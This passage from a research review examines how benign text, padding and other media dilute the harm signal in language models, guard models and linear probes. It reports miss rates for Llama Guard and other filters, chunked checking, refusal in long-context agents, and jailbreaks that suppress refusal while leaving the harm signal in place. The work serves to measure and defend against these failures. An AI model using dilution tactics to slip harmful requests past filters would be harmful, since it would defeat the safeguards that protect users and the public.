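However, these methods compute z with a learned feature extractor, z = g(h). If g is nonlinear, applying it to averaged activations generally does not give the average of their features, so the proof no longer applies to averaged activations.

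A curved boundary is not necessarily better. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) found that concepts occupy approximately convex regions in models of images, audio, text and several other kinds of data, and that fine-tuning generally made these regions more convex. If harmless prompts also occupy a convex region, a detector that traced its edge perfectly would still classify every average of harmless parts as harmless.

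### "Both present" and "exactly one present"

It matters a great deal whether the parts add or average. Let f₁ be 1 if a prompt mentions one ingredient and 0 if it doesn't, let f₂ do the same for another ingredient, and give each feature its own entry in the activation. If features add, a prompt with both ingredients is at (1, 1), and the linear rule

f₁ + f₂ − 1.5 > 0

detects "both present". Its score is 0.5 with both ingredients, −0.5 with one and −1.5 with neither.

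Text about the first ingredient is at (1, 0) and text about the second is at (0, 1). If a mixture's position is the average of its parts' positions, an equal mixture is at (0.5, 0.5). The rule gives all three a score of −0.5. Changing the weights cannot put the mixture on one side of the boundary and both parts on the other, because the mixture's score is always halfway between theirs.

Averaging discards the number of items. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) makes the same point more generally. Sums can represent any function of a multiset, a collection that may contain repeats, whereas the mean gives some different multisets the same value. For example, one copy of an item has the same mean as three copies.

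A transformer can sometimes recover a count from an average. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a small transformer that determines whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Its first attention layer averages over the string and a special marker token, which gives k/n, the share of 1s, and 1/n, the share of the marker. Later steps can work out the count k from these two values.

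The same method also works for detecting that both ingredients are present. Suppose each ingredient is one token and every prompt also contains one marker, whose share is m. The rule f₁ + f₂ − 1.5m > 0 scores a prompt with one ingredient at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and a prompt with both at 2/3 − 0.5 = 1/6, so a linear rule detects the combination even though the attention is still averaging. This is consistent with the convexity result because the combined prompt contains only one marker, not one for each part, so its activation is no longer an average of the activations of the two shorter prompts.

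Chat templates supply such fixed tokens in every prompt, but they may not help much in long prompts. With n tokens in total, the score for both ingredients is 0.5/n, or 0.0005 for a thousand tokens. The sign is right at any length, but a little noise would hide it when the score is this small. The 1/n scaling agrees with an earlier theorem by Hahn, which Chiang and Cholak set out to examine. Hahn showed that, under certain conditions, changing one input symbol changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

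"Exactly one present", which logicians call exclusive or (XOR), is harder. Consider red-cell transfusions between people who all have blood type A or B. Let f₁ be 1 if the patient has type A and f₂ be 1 if the donor does. The transfusion is dangerous when exactly one of these is 1. Every linear score satisfies

s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(1, 1) + s(0, 0)

A correct detector would need both terms on the left to be positive and neither term on the right to be positive, which is impossible. So no linear rule can detect the mismatch from f₁ and f₂ alone, even if the features add. A linear rule can detect it if an earlier layer has computed the product f₁f₂, which is 1 only when both features are present. The rule f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂ − 0.5 > 0 then flags both mismatches and passes both matches.

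### Do representations add?

Some of the oldest evidence favours addition. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reports that the sum of the vectors for "Russian" and "river" is close to the vector for "Volga River". The proposed explanation is that these vectors behave like logarithms of probabilities, so adding them multiplies the probabilities. A context word gets a high product only if both vectors give it a high probability, so the sum works like a logical AND.

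Similar results exist for transformers. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) finds that the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" is almost as similar to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" is. This doesn't show whether the parts add or average, because the comparison uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, and the sum of two vectors differs from their average only in length.

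How well the approximation works also depends on the model and the layer. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could rebuild the vectors of unseen combinations by adding up the contributions of their attributes. The additive pattern was stronger in deeper layers but declined at the top layer. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Aya and Gemma 2, separately computed vectors for two pieces of a word add up to a vector resembling the whole word's. In Llama, this works only if the model has read both pieces together. The averaging model takes h_harmful and h_benign from separate runs, so it may be wrong for a model like Llama even before we consider dilution.

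One vector can also represent several parts of a text separately. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains linear probes in terms of filler-role structure, in which a vector is a sum of items, each tied to its position or grammatical role. Probes trained on sentence vectors recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. If a model represented a harmful request separately from the benign text around it in this way, a probe could in principle detect the request regardless of that text. But these experiments used words, phrases and short sentences, so the results may not extend to a forty-page document.

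### How far attention averages

Inside a single attention head, the averaging is literal. The head computes a number eᵢ for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into weights with the softmax function:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

An attention head's weights are positive and add up to 1, so its output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. The convexity result therefore applies to any linear readout of one head's output. However, the weights depend on the content of the tokens, so the harmful share of the output can be much larger than the harmful share of the text.

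Suppose there are H harmful and B benign tokens, and the logit of every harmful token is higher by Δ. The effective harmful share is

p = H·exp(Δ) / (H·exp(Δ) + B)

With Δ = 0, this is the ordinary share. In the worked example, the limit of 300 benign tokens becomes 300·exp(Δ), or about 2,200 for Δ = 2.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues measured the gap between each attention head's largest and smallest logits while Gemma 2B read about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.69, with a maximum of 14.78. If the logits of harmful tokens exceeded those of benign tokens by the average gap, it would take about 89,000 benign tokens to hide 100 harmful ones. At the maximum gap, it would take nearly 800 million. These figures are optimistic because heads may not give harmful text their highest logits, but they show that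 the proportion of harmful tokens may matter little.

Any fixed gap becomes too small once the input is long enough. Veličković and colleagues proved that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, every softmax attention weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows without bound. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a relevant token's advantage must grow in proportion to ln N to keep its attention weight constant among N tokens.

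Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, a study of document search rather than safety. They trained a small model to read a collection of documents and a query, then name the document that answered the query. Because an attention layer's output is a sum over tokens, they could split it into the part from the right document and the part from everything else. They then compared the length of the first part with the length of the whole output.

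With 500 documents, the median ratio at one important layer was 0.91, even though the right document made up only about 0.2% of the text, so the model was not simply averaging its input. But the ratio fell to 0.19 with 2,500 documents and to 0.01 with 10,000 (about a million tokens). The output as a whole shrank by only about 36%, so material from irrelevant documents had largely replaced the relevant material.

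With 2,500 documents, at least one individual head in that layer still ranked the right document first for 51% of queries. Restricting the later layers to the 256 documents that an earlier layer scored highest raised accuracy on the largest collection from 0.2% to 18.8%. These numbers probably don't transfer directly to harmful content, because the query specified what to look for, many of the irrelevant documents were deliberately similar to the right one, and the largest collections were far longer than anything in the model's training. The experiment still shows that attention can favour a tiny part of the input very strongly and yet lose it when the input is longer.

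A small attention weight does not necessarily hide the harmful part. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that the layer can remove irrelevant tokens' contributions if they lie in separate dimensions from the relevant ones. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales an activation, can then restore the strength of what remains. If harmful text contributes (6, 0) with attention weight p and benign text contributes (0, 0), the average is (6p, 0). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (1, 0) for any p above zero. Chiang and Cholak similarly used layer normalisation to keep their transformer's confidence high on long strings. However, most implementations add a small constant for numerical stability, and with that constant their transformer's confidence still declined with length, though more slowly.

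### Computing the combination first

Attention averages within a head, but the outputs of different heads add. If one head retrieves the first ingredient and another retrieves the second, the token that receives both has feature values (1, 1), not (0.5, 0.5). The MLP can then compute the conjunction with a single neuron, whose output max(0, f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 when both ingredients are present and 0 otherwise. A later linear probe can read that value like any other feature.

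A model has too few neurons to dedicate one to every possible pair of features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) therefore examines how one layer could compute the AND of every pair at once, provided that only a few features are active at a time. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks on this task, typically using 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs formed by 100 inputs, with three inputs active. The networks learned an approximate solution in which every neuron contributes to every pair.

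Each neuron in this solution gives every input one of two weights, for example 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For a particular pair of inputs, the linear readout adds the outputs of the neurons that give both inputs the same weight and subtracts the outputs of those that give them different weights. With suitable scaling, the total is close to 1 if both inputs are present and close to 0 otherwise. Other readout weights give any other function of the two inputs, including XOR.

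The method depends on few features being active. When 10 or more of the 100 inputs were active, training began to produce worse solutions, especially in networks with few neurons. One such solution amounted to 0.4(f₁ + f₂), which adds the features instead of computing their conjunction. A long and varied prompt also activates many features, so benign text might disrupt a conjunction without weakening either of the features it combines.

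Evidence from full-sized language models is mixed. The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* covers experiments in which linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the XOR of two unrelated features, such as whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". One participant tried something similar on another model and reached over 90% accuracy on the individual features but at most 75% on their XOR. A rule for "at least one present" would score 75% on the XOR if the four cases were equally common, since it is wrong only when both features are present. Another participant suggested that the XOR may be a side effect of how a model processes the two features. If they compete for the same attention heads, each will be represented slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe could use that difference.

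Clearer evidence that a model can refuse a combination comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who report that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will advertise either one alone. A linear rule applied to an average of the two acceptable requests could not produce that refusal. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular harms feed into more general features for harmful requests, which promote refusal. The features that influence refusal fall into several loose groups, which they take to suggest "a refusal mechanism more complicated than a single linear binary classifier". This fits the refusal cones of Wollschläger and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about whether a linear probe would work. If a layer has computed a feature for the dangerous combination, one linear boundary after that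 layer may be enough.

### Measuring how the parts combine

The weakness of a linear detector on mixed prompts thus depends on how the model combines the parts before the boundary. For a prompt with one harmful part, a researcher can measure this by scoring the harmful part alone, the benign part alone and the mixture, all at the same layer and token position. The effective harmful share is

λ = (s_mixed − s_benign) / (s_harmful − s_benign)

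In the worked example, 100 harmful and 900 benign tokens should score −1.2 under simple averaging, with λ equal to the harmful token share of 0.1. A score of 5.2 would give λ = 0.9 and show that the harmful part dominates the activation. A score above 6 or below −2 would rule out any average of the two separate activations. Repeating the measurement with more benign text would show whether λ follows the harmful token share or stays high until the text is much longer. Splitting the attention output by source, as Gollapudi and colleagues did, could then show whether attention to the harmful tokens explains the result.

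Composed harm calls for four prompts: one with both ingredients, one with each ingredient alone, and one with neither. Neutral text of the same length should replace whatever is missing. The quantity to compute is the interaction:

I = s(both) − s(first only) − s(second only) + s(neither)

If the parts add, or average with fixed weights, I is zero. Suppose a prompt with neither ingredient scores −2 and a prompt with either one alone scores −1. If their effects add, a prompt with both scores 0. If it instead scored 4, I would be 4, which would suggest that the model had computed something about the combination.

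The parts also compete for attention, so the quantity *I* may differ from zero even for harmless pairs. The dangerous pairs therefore need harmless ones as a control. Even if *I* is near zero, the model may represent the danger in a direction that the probe does not measure.

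## How models and filters respond as the harmful share falls

Measuring the effective harmful share requires access to a model's activations. It is easier to vary how much of an input is harmful and count how often a model refuses it or a filter flags it. In most of these experiments, refusals and flags become rarer as the benign share grows, as the averaging model predicts. But adding benign text also lengthens the input, changes where the harmful passage sits, and can push that passage beyond the part a filter reads. A harmless-sounding task can also reduce refusals, even if all the supplied text is harmful.

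### Harmful text in a harmless task

Chu and colleagues measured how the task affected the responses of nine models. They paired 1,357 harmful texts, about 311 tokens long on average, with nine harmless tasks, such as translating, summarising or explaining the text. They used OpenAI's Moderation API both to select the texts and to judge the responses.

GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses in an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro in 3.5. The older GPT-4 Turbo did so in 1.9, and Llama 3 in 0.2. Across all the models, translation led to a harmful response 51% of the time, compared with 7% for writing new posts on the text's topic. The average also differed by type of harm, at 4.8 tasks for graphic violence and 0.9 for hate.

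Dilution cannot explain these results, because the only benign text in each prompt was a short instruction. Some of the translations would not count as failures under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec.

To find out whether the models could recognise the harm, Chu and colleagues asked six of them to check each of 94 texts from the hate category before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the rates for Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo fell below 5%. The models' verdicts matched what they then did more than 93.5% of the time. So the models could usually recognise that a text was harmful, but often didn't act on this when simply asked to translate it. The prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, which may account for some of the improvement. Because all 94 texts were harmful, the test could not measure how much over-refusal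 the check would cause.

### Changing the harmful share

The same six models then translated inputs with different harmful shares. Each input had ten pieces of about 100 tokens. At 10%, one harmful piece came before nine harmless ones. At 30%, the input began with three copies of the harmful piece, and at 100% it consisted of ten copies.

Raising the harmful share from 10% to 100% lowered the rate of harmful responses by 48.9 percentage points on Gemma, 34.4 on Llama 2, 28.9 on Llama 3 and 32.2 on GPT-4 Turbo, though not in perfectly even steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed almost no change because it rarely refused at any share. Vicuna's results were hard to interpret because its output became unstable at low shares.

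This test changed the amount of harmful text along with its share, but a separate test of length helps distinguish their effects. When the input contained only copies of one harmful piece, adding more copies barely changed the rate of harmful responses on most models. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, the rate rose by up to 7.8 and 21.1 points near the maximum input length. Extra copies evidently do little to provoke a refusal, so the benign text probably caused most of the difference between inputs that were 10% harmful and those that were 100% harmful.

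The position of the harmful text is harder to rule out as an explanation. The harmful pieces always came first, so when they made up 10% of the input, about 900 benign tokens separated them from the model's answer. At 100%, the harmful text continued to the end of the input. Chu and colleagues also tested one harmful piece among five, and Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo gave the fewest harmful responses when that piece came last. Some of the apparent effect of the harmful share may therefore come from how close the harmful text is to the answer.

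In the same position test, Llama 3's rate peaked at 80.0% when the harmful piece was third, and Llama 2's peaked at 51.1% when it was fourth. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer harmful responses when the piece was in the middle, but Chu and colleagues read the translations and found that these models had left out the middle of the text. Harmful output can therefore drop because a model skipped the harmful passage rather than because it refused.

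The share test is also artificial because it repeats one harmful piece. When Chu and colleagues used five different harmful pieces instead of five copies of one, GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell by 30 points, and Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 also gave fewer. Models may therefore refuse a real document with several distinct harmful passages more often than the share test suggests.

All of these follow-up tests used one category of harm and models from 2024 or earlier. The effect also depended on the task. When GPT-4 Turbo had to write new posts instead of translating, lowering the harmful share from 100% to 10% raised its rate by only 7.4 points. Human annotators judged the responses because Chu and colleagues found that length and harmful share also made automatic classifiers unreliable, which is a problem for any study that uses one to measure dilution.

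### Finding the harmful sentences

Researchers can also test whether a model recognizes harmful content without giving it anything to refuse. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) gave three models a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from collections of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, all small and now fairly old.

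Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed lowered both recall (the share of harmful sentences that the model listed) and precision (the share of listed sentences that were harmful). The fall in recall is better evidence that the model's judgments changed, because precision can fall even if the model judges every sentence as before. Suppose it lists 90% of harmful sentences and 10% of harmless ones. With ten of each, it lists nine harmful sentences and one harmless one, so precision is 90%. With 190 harmless sentences instead of ten, it still lists nine harmful ones but also lists 19 harmless ones, so precision falls to 32%.

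Adding sentences also made the prompts longer, but another test kept the length fixed. At each length from 600 to 6,000 tokens, Llama 3's recall rose as the harmful share increased from 5% to 50%. Dilution thus seems to affect recognition as well as refusal, at least in models of this size. The number of sentences the model listed stayed close to the true number of harmful ones, even when many of its choices were wrong. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a longer list helps the model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones.

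Llama 3 found harmful sentences most reliably in the first third of the prompt and least reliably in the last third. The pattern was roughly reversed in the translation test, where Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo were most cautious about harmful text at the end. The effect of position evidently depends on the model and the task, so researchers cannot correct for it with a single rule.

### Filters and benign text

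Chu and colleagues tested four external filters (three versions of Llama Guard and the Moderation API) on the 94 hate texts. They gave each filter each text alone, then placed the text among three news articles of 250 to 350 words each. Finally, they split the mixed input into chunks of at most 300 words and had the filter check each chunk separately.

The figures reported below measure how often Qwen3 produced a harmful translation despite the filter. Qwen3 translated nearly everything that reached it, so these figures are close to the filters' own miss rates.

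| Filter | Harmful text alone | With news articles | With news articles, in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 97.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 78.7% | 3.2% |
| Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Detection fell by at least 0.25 for the Llama Guard versions but by only about 0.05 for the Moderation API, although Chu and colleagues report a fall of at least 0.25 for all four filters. The API's perfect score on the harmful texts alone was guaranteed, because it was used to select them, but it is unclear why its detection fell so much less when articles were added.

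Checking the text in chunks recovered nearly all of the loss for Llama Guard 3 but much less for the original Llama Guard. A 300-word chunk can still mix part of an article with the harmful text, or contain only part of the harmful text, so some dilution may have remained.

### Separating dilution from length

The news articles made the inputs longer as well as more benign. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tried to separate these effects in 15 configurations of guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They made inputs of 256 to 32,768 words by placing harmful passages from 17 safety benchmarks inside Wikipedia text. For comparison, they made inputs of the same lengths by repeating a harmful passage.

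With Wikipedia text, the guards' average recall fell 51 points, from 76.0% at the shortest length to 25.1% at the longest. With repeated harmful text, it fell 18 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%. Length alone may therefore account for about a third of the drop with Wikipedia text. The true fraction could be higher, because each extra copy of the harmful text gives the guard another chance to detect it, which may offset some of the effect of length.

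Another comparison supports dilution. Chen and colleagues found that six guards caught 47.8% of harmful inputs when given the whole text and 70.2% when given only the harmful passage. When given an equal amount of benign text instead, the guards caught only 24.0%, so shortening the input did not help by itself. Some of those detections were presumably false alarms of the kind that guards also raise on safe text.

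Guards also caught fewer harmful prompts as the harmful share fell, from 73.7% when the harmful passage made up at least half of the words to 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. The decline was similar when conversations, computer code or Chinese Wikipedia articles replaced the English Wikipedia text, but at the longest length the six guards caught 49.0% of harmful inputs with code and 27.3% with conversations.

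Recall fell much more for some guards than for others. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell from 83.7% to 68.9%, while WildGuard's fell from 86.4% to 0.1%. But at the longest length, nearly 40% of WildGuard's outputs contained no readable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. Failing to give a verdict is a serious fault in a guard, but it is different from classifying harmful text as safe.

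In 11 of the 15 configurations, the guards also became more accurate on safe inputs as length increased. In the strict setting of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which is typical, recall on harmful inputs fell from 87.9% to 33.5%, while the share of safe inputs it passed rose from 84.8% to 95.3%. This pattern is consistent with benign text pushing every score towards "safe". A lower threshold for long inputs might therefore recover some of the lost recall, though these figures are not enough to estimate how much.

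Chen and colleagues also looked for a cause inside six of the guards. They measured attention to the harmful passage from the last token, where the guard produces its verdict. This attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest inputs, while the length grew 128-fold. The drop was large, but much smaller than it would have been if the guards had weighted all words equally. The score for "unsafe" also fell relative to the score for "safe". Neither change appeared systematically with repeated harmful text.

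Recall rose by 6.4 points when attention to the harmful passage was artificially increased eightfold in the 5% of heads that most consistently favoured it. The same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. This is evidence that attention plays a causal role, but removing the benign text altogether had a much larger effect, so weak attention in these heads may be only part of the explanation.

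### Checking a long input in pieces

Dividing the input into short pieces restores a high harmful share in at least one of them, provided the harm is visible within a single piece. Chen and colleagues had six guards check pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if the guard judged any piece unsafe. For each guard and input length, they used separate data to choose the best piece size, or no division if that worked better. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 40.2 without division to 79.4 with it at the longest input length, but only from 82.7 to 85.0 at the shortest.

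The guards that already performed well gained little. The average change across five test sets was −0.1 points for PolyGuard and +1.8 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, compared with +40.0 for NVIDIA's NemotronGuard V3. False alarms also accumulate when one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole document. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of benign pieces, independently of one another, it will flag 63% of benign documents with 100 pieces. The F1 score penalises false alarms, but they would be a bigger problem for a service where harmful documents are rare.

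Some filters miss harmful text because it lies outside the part of the input they process. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a multilingual guard, most guard models have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. If the operator cuts off the rest, a harmful passage beyond the cut cannot affect the verdict, whatever the harmful share. HaloGuard instead moves a 1,024-token window through the whole input in steps of 512 tokens. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so a short passage split by the edge of one window is usually intact in another.

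Truncation is unlikely to explain the Llama Guard results. The harmful text was the second of the four pieces, probably within the first 1,024 tokens, and the benign text around it changed the verdict.

### Adding images, sound and video

Benign material in other media can also dilute evidence of harm. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested systems that generate video with sound from combinations of text, images, audio and video, along with the guards that screen their inputs. They call a request diluted if some but not all of its inputs are harmful on their own.

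In a paired test, they started with 100 harmful inputs, 25 of each type, and combined each with one, two and then three benign inputs of other types. The harmful input stayed the same throughout. Three guards could read all four types, and their recall was as follows:

| Guard | One benign input | Two benign inputs | Three benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 79% | 70% | 60% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 73% | 59% | 56% |
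| PerceptGuard | 76% | 89% | 79% |

With 100 requests at each stage, each figure has a standard error of roughly three to five points. The overall falls of 19 and 17 points are probably real, but PerceptGuard's change from 76% to 79% could easily be chance. On separate, wholly benign requests, Qwen3-Omni wrongly flagged 9.8% of those with two inputs and 12.0% of those with three, so it had not simply become more lenient.

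PerceptGuard is Jiang and colleagues' own guard, and they trained it to resist dilution. If r is its risk score for the harmful input alone and R is its score for the whole request, training adds the penalty

max(0, r − R − 0.05)

For example, if the harmful input scores 0.9 alone and the whole request scores 0.6, the penalty is 0.25. If the whole request scores 0.87, there is no penalty. Adding this penalty and two related ones to ordinary training raised recall on a larger set of diluted requests from 68.0% to 72.6%. This modest improvement suggests that a guard's sensitivity to benign material depends partly on its training. On 550 benign requests, PerceptGuard's false positive rate was 8.6%, lower than Qwen3-Omni's (10.2%) and GuardReasoner-Omni's (24.0%).

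Measuring recall alone is also misleading for guards that can't read every type of input, because their recall can rise even if they get no better at finding the harmful evidence. This happened with SingGuard, which reads only text and images. With one benign input, it flagged 42 of the 75 requests it could process (56%), and with three, it flagged 70 of 100. But in 50 of those 100 requests, the harm was in audio or video that SingGuard never received, so at least 20 of its 70 correct flags must have been responses to benign text and images.

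The generators showed no common trend. As the number of benign inputs went from one to three, the rate of harmful videos fell from 97% to 86% for LTX-2, but rose from 30% to 36% for Seedance2 and from 79% to 83% for MiniMax-H3. Each benign input also adds length and a new type of material, and the paired test did not control for either.

### Refusal in long-context agents

Dilution should make refusals rarer as benign material accumulates. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps using tools such as a search engine. The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools. Refusals became rarer in some agents but not in others.

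When random tokens followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half the initial rate according to its results. GPT-5 refused very often at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until the input approached its limit of 128,000 tokens, when its refusals jumped.

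The models were also losing their ability to do the tasks. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score dropped from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's dropped to zero, although both have advertised context windows of at least a million tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A model that is failing at the tasks may stop or decline for reasons unrelated to harm, so its refusal rate is hard to interpret without its results on harmless tasks with the same padding. The researchers also used the models through commercial services, whose own filters may have affected the results.

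The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks best when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by related encyclopedia articles, then random tokens, and worst when it was descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast kept more of their ability when the padding came before the task than after it. Random tokens are a poor substitute for the benign part of a real document because the model has probably seen little text like them in training.

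The effect also varies in ordinary conversations. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, mixed benign and harmful examples of compliance. More benign examples reduced later harmful compliance in two models, made no significant difference in a third and slightly increased it in a fourth.

Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small percentage of agents' refusals came only after the agent had begun to use its tools. A refusal rate does not distinguish these from immediate refusals, even though the agent may already have gathered information or taken other steps towards the harmful goal.

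## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Chu and colleagues found that several models refused to translate harmful text much more often when they had to check it for harm first. Without the check, the models' activations might not have represented the text as harmful, or they might have done so without the models refusing. Benign material could disrupt either recognition or refusal. A probe that detects harm in the activations could still catch prompts that the model wrongly answers if only refusal is disrupted, but it will probably fail along with the model if recognition is disrupted.

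The refusal direction alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the prompts used to compute it differ in both harm and refusal.

### Two tokens and two directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template. They had noticed that a model may stop refusing a prompt when the template's closing marker is missing, which suggested that something important happens between these two tokens.

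To separate harm from refusal, they used the model's mistakes. Most harmful prompts are refused and most harmless ones answered, so in these two groups harm and refusal always occur together. The informative prompts are the harmful ones that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. Zhao and colleagues checked which of the two ordinary groups these prompts most resembled at each token:

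| Prompts | Closest group at the last instruction token | Closest group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Activations at the last instruction token clustered mainly by whether the prompt was harmful, and those at the last template token mainly by whether the model was about to refuse. The clusters overlapped in both cases.

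The harmfulness direction is the difference in mean activations at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. Adding either direction to a harmless prompt's activations makes the model refuse, so the refusal rate cannot show that the two directions do different things.

### The reply-inversion test

Ordinarily, a model that judges a prompt harmful responds with words of refusal. Zhao and colleagues designed a test, called reply inversion, in which the same judgement should instead lead to a word of agreement. They took an instruction, such as a request to make a cake, and added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

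They first recorded the normal answer, which should be "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a request to make a bomb. They then repeated the question while changing the activations along one direction at a time. For the harmless request they added the harmfulness direction, and for the harmful request they subtracted it. They added the refusal direction in both cases. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the typical outcomes as follows:

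| Request | Normal answer | Harmfulness direction changed | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

The clearest result is for the harmfulness direction, which produces a refusal in an ordinary prompt but produced "Certainly" here. If it simply promoted refusal words, it would have made "No" more likely. It seems to change the model's assessment of the request, and the model then gives the answer that fits that assessment.

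The refusal direction produced "No" for both requests. For the bomb, a stronger judgement of harm would have produced "Yes", so the direction evidently promotes negative words. The cake result is harder to interpret because "No" was already the right answer. The refusal direction might also have made the cake seem slightly more harmful, with the push towards "No" hiding the effect. Answering "No" to a question is also different from declining to answer it. The test shows that the two directions have different main effects, but it does not rule out that the refusal direction contains some information about harm.

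### How separate the directions are

The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between them across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked around layer 12 and dropped in layers 20 to 28, with the directions nearly perpendicular by layer 27. A single figure such as 0.1 therefore describes one model at a particular depth, and someone who measured only at layer 12 might conclude that harmfulness and refusal were the same thing.

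The harm direction also depends on how activations are read from the prompt's tokens. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed harm directions in four small instruction-tuned models, first from the last template token, as Arditi and colleagues did, and then from the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 when applied to activations read the other way. So a large angle between two directions doesn't by itself mean that they represent different concepts. The reply-inversion test is more persuasive because it measures effects instead of angles.

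Removing refusal is another way to test whether recognising harm is separate from deciding to refuse. Llorente-Saguer compared instruction-tuned models with versions whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. The AUROC for detecting harmful prompts differed by no more than 0.003. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its internal representation of harm. They also found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) reduce the refusal signal without reversing the harmfulness signal.

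If the harm signal remains even when the model doesn't refuse, it should be useful for detecting harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt by whether its activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. It correctly classified 75% of one type of disguised harmful prompt given to Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

The choice of token is a problem for mixed prompts. When a user asks for a translation and then pastes in a long document, the last instruction token may be the final word of a harmless closing paragraph. That token carries a harm signal only if attention has brought the signal forward from a dangerous paragraph earlier in the document. Zhao and colleagues' results show that the last instruction token is a good place to look for harm in an ordinary request, which is a much easier case.

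### Harm detected but not refused

A model can give a harmful answer even when its activations indicate that the prompt is harmful. Li and Harris (2026) found this in *SafeDepth*, a study of models that skip some layers to save computation. They trained a linear probe at each layer on the activation of the last input token, and the probe at layer 16 reached an AUROC of 0.946 on held-out prompts. They then examined 200 harmful prompts, of which 62 were on the dangerous side of the boundary at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer.

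That is 31% of the prompts, but the share is probably lower in an ordinary model, because skipping layers weakens refusal. On harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the full Llama-3-8B model gave harmful responses 8.33% of the time, while FlexiDepth, a version that can skip layers 17 to 32, gave them 41.67% of the time.

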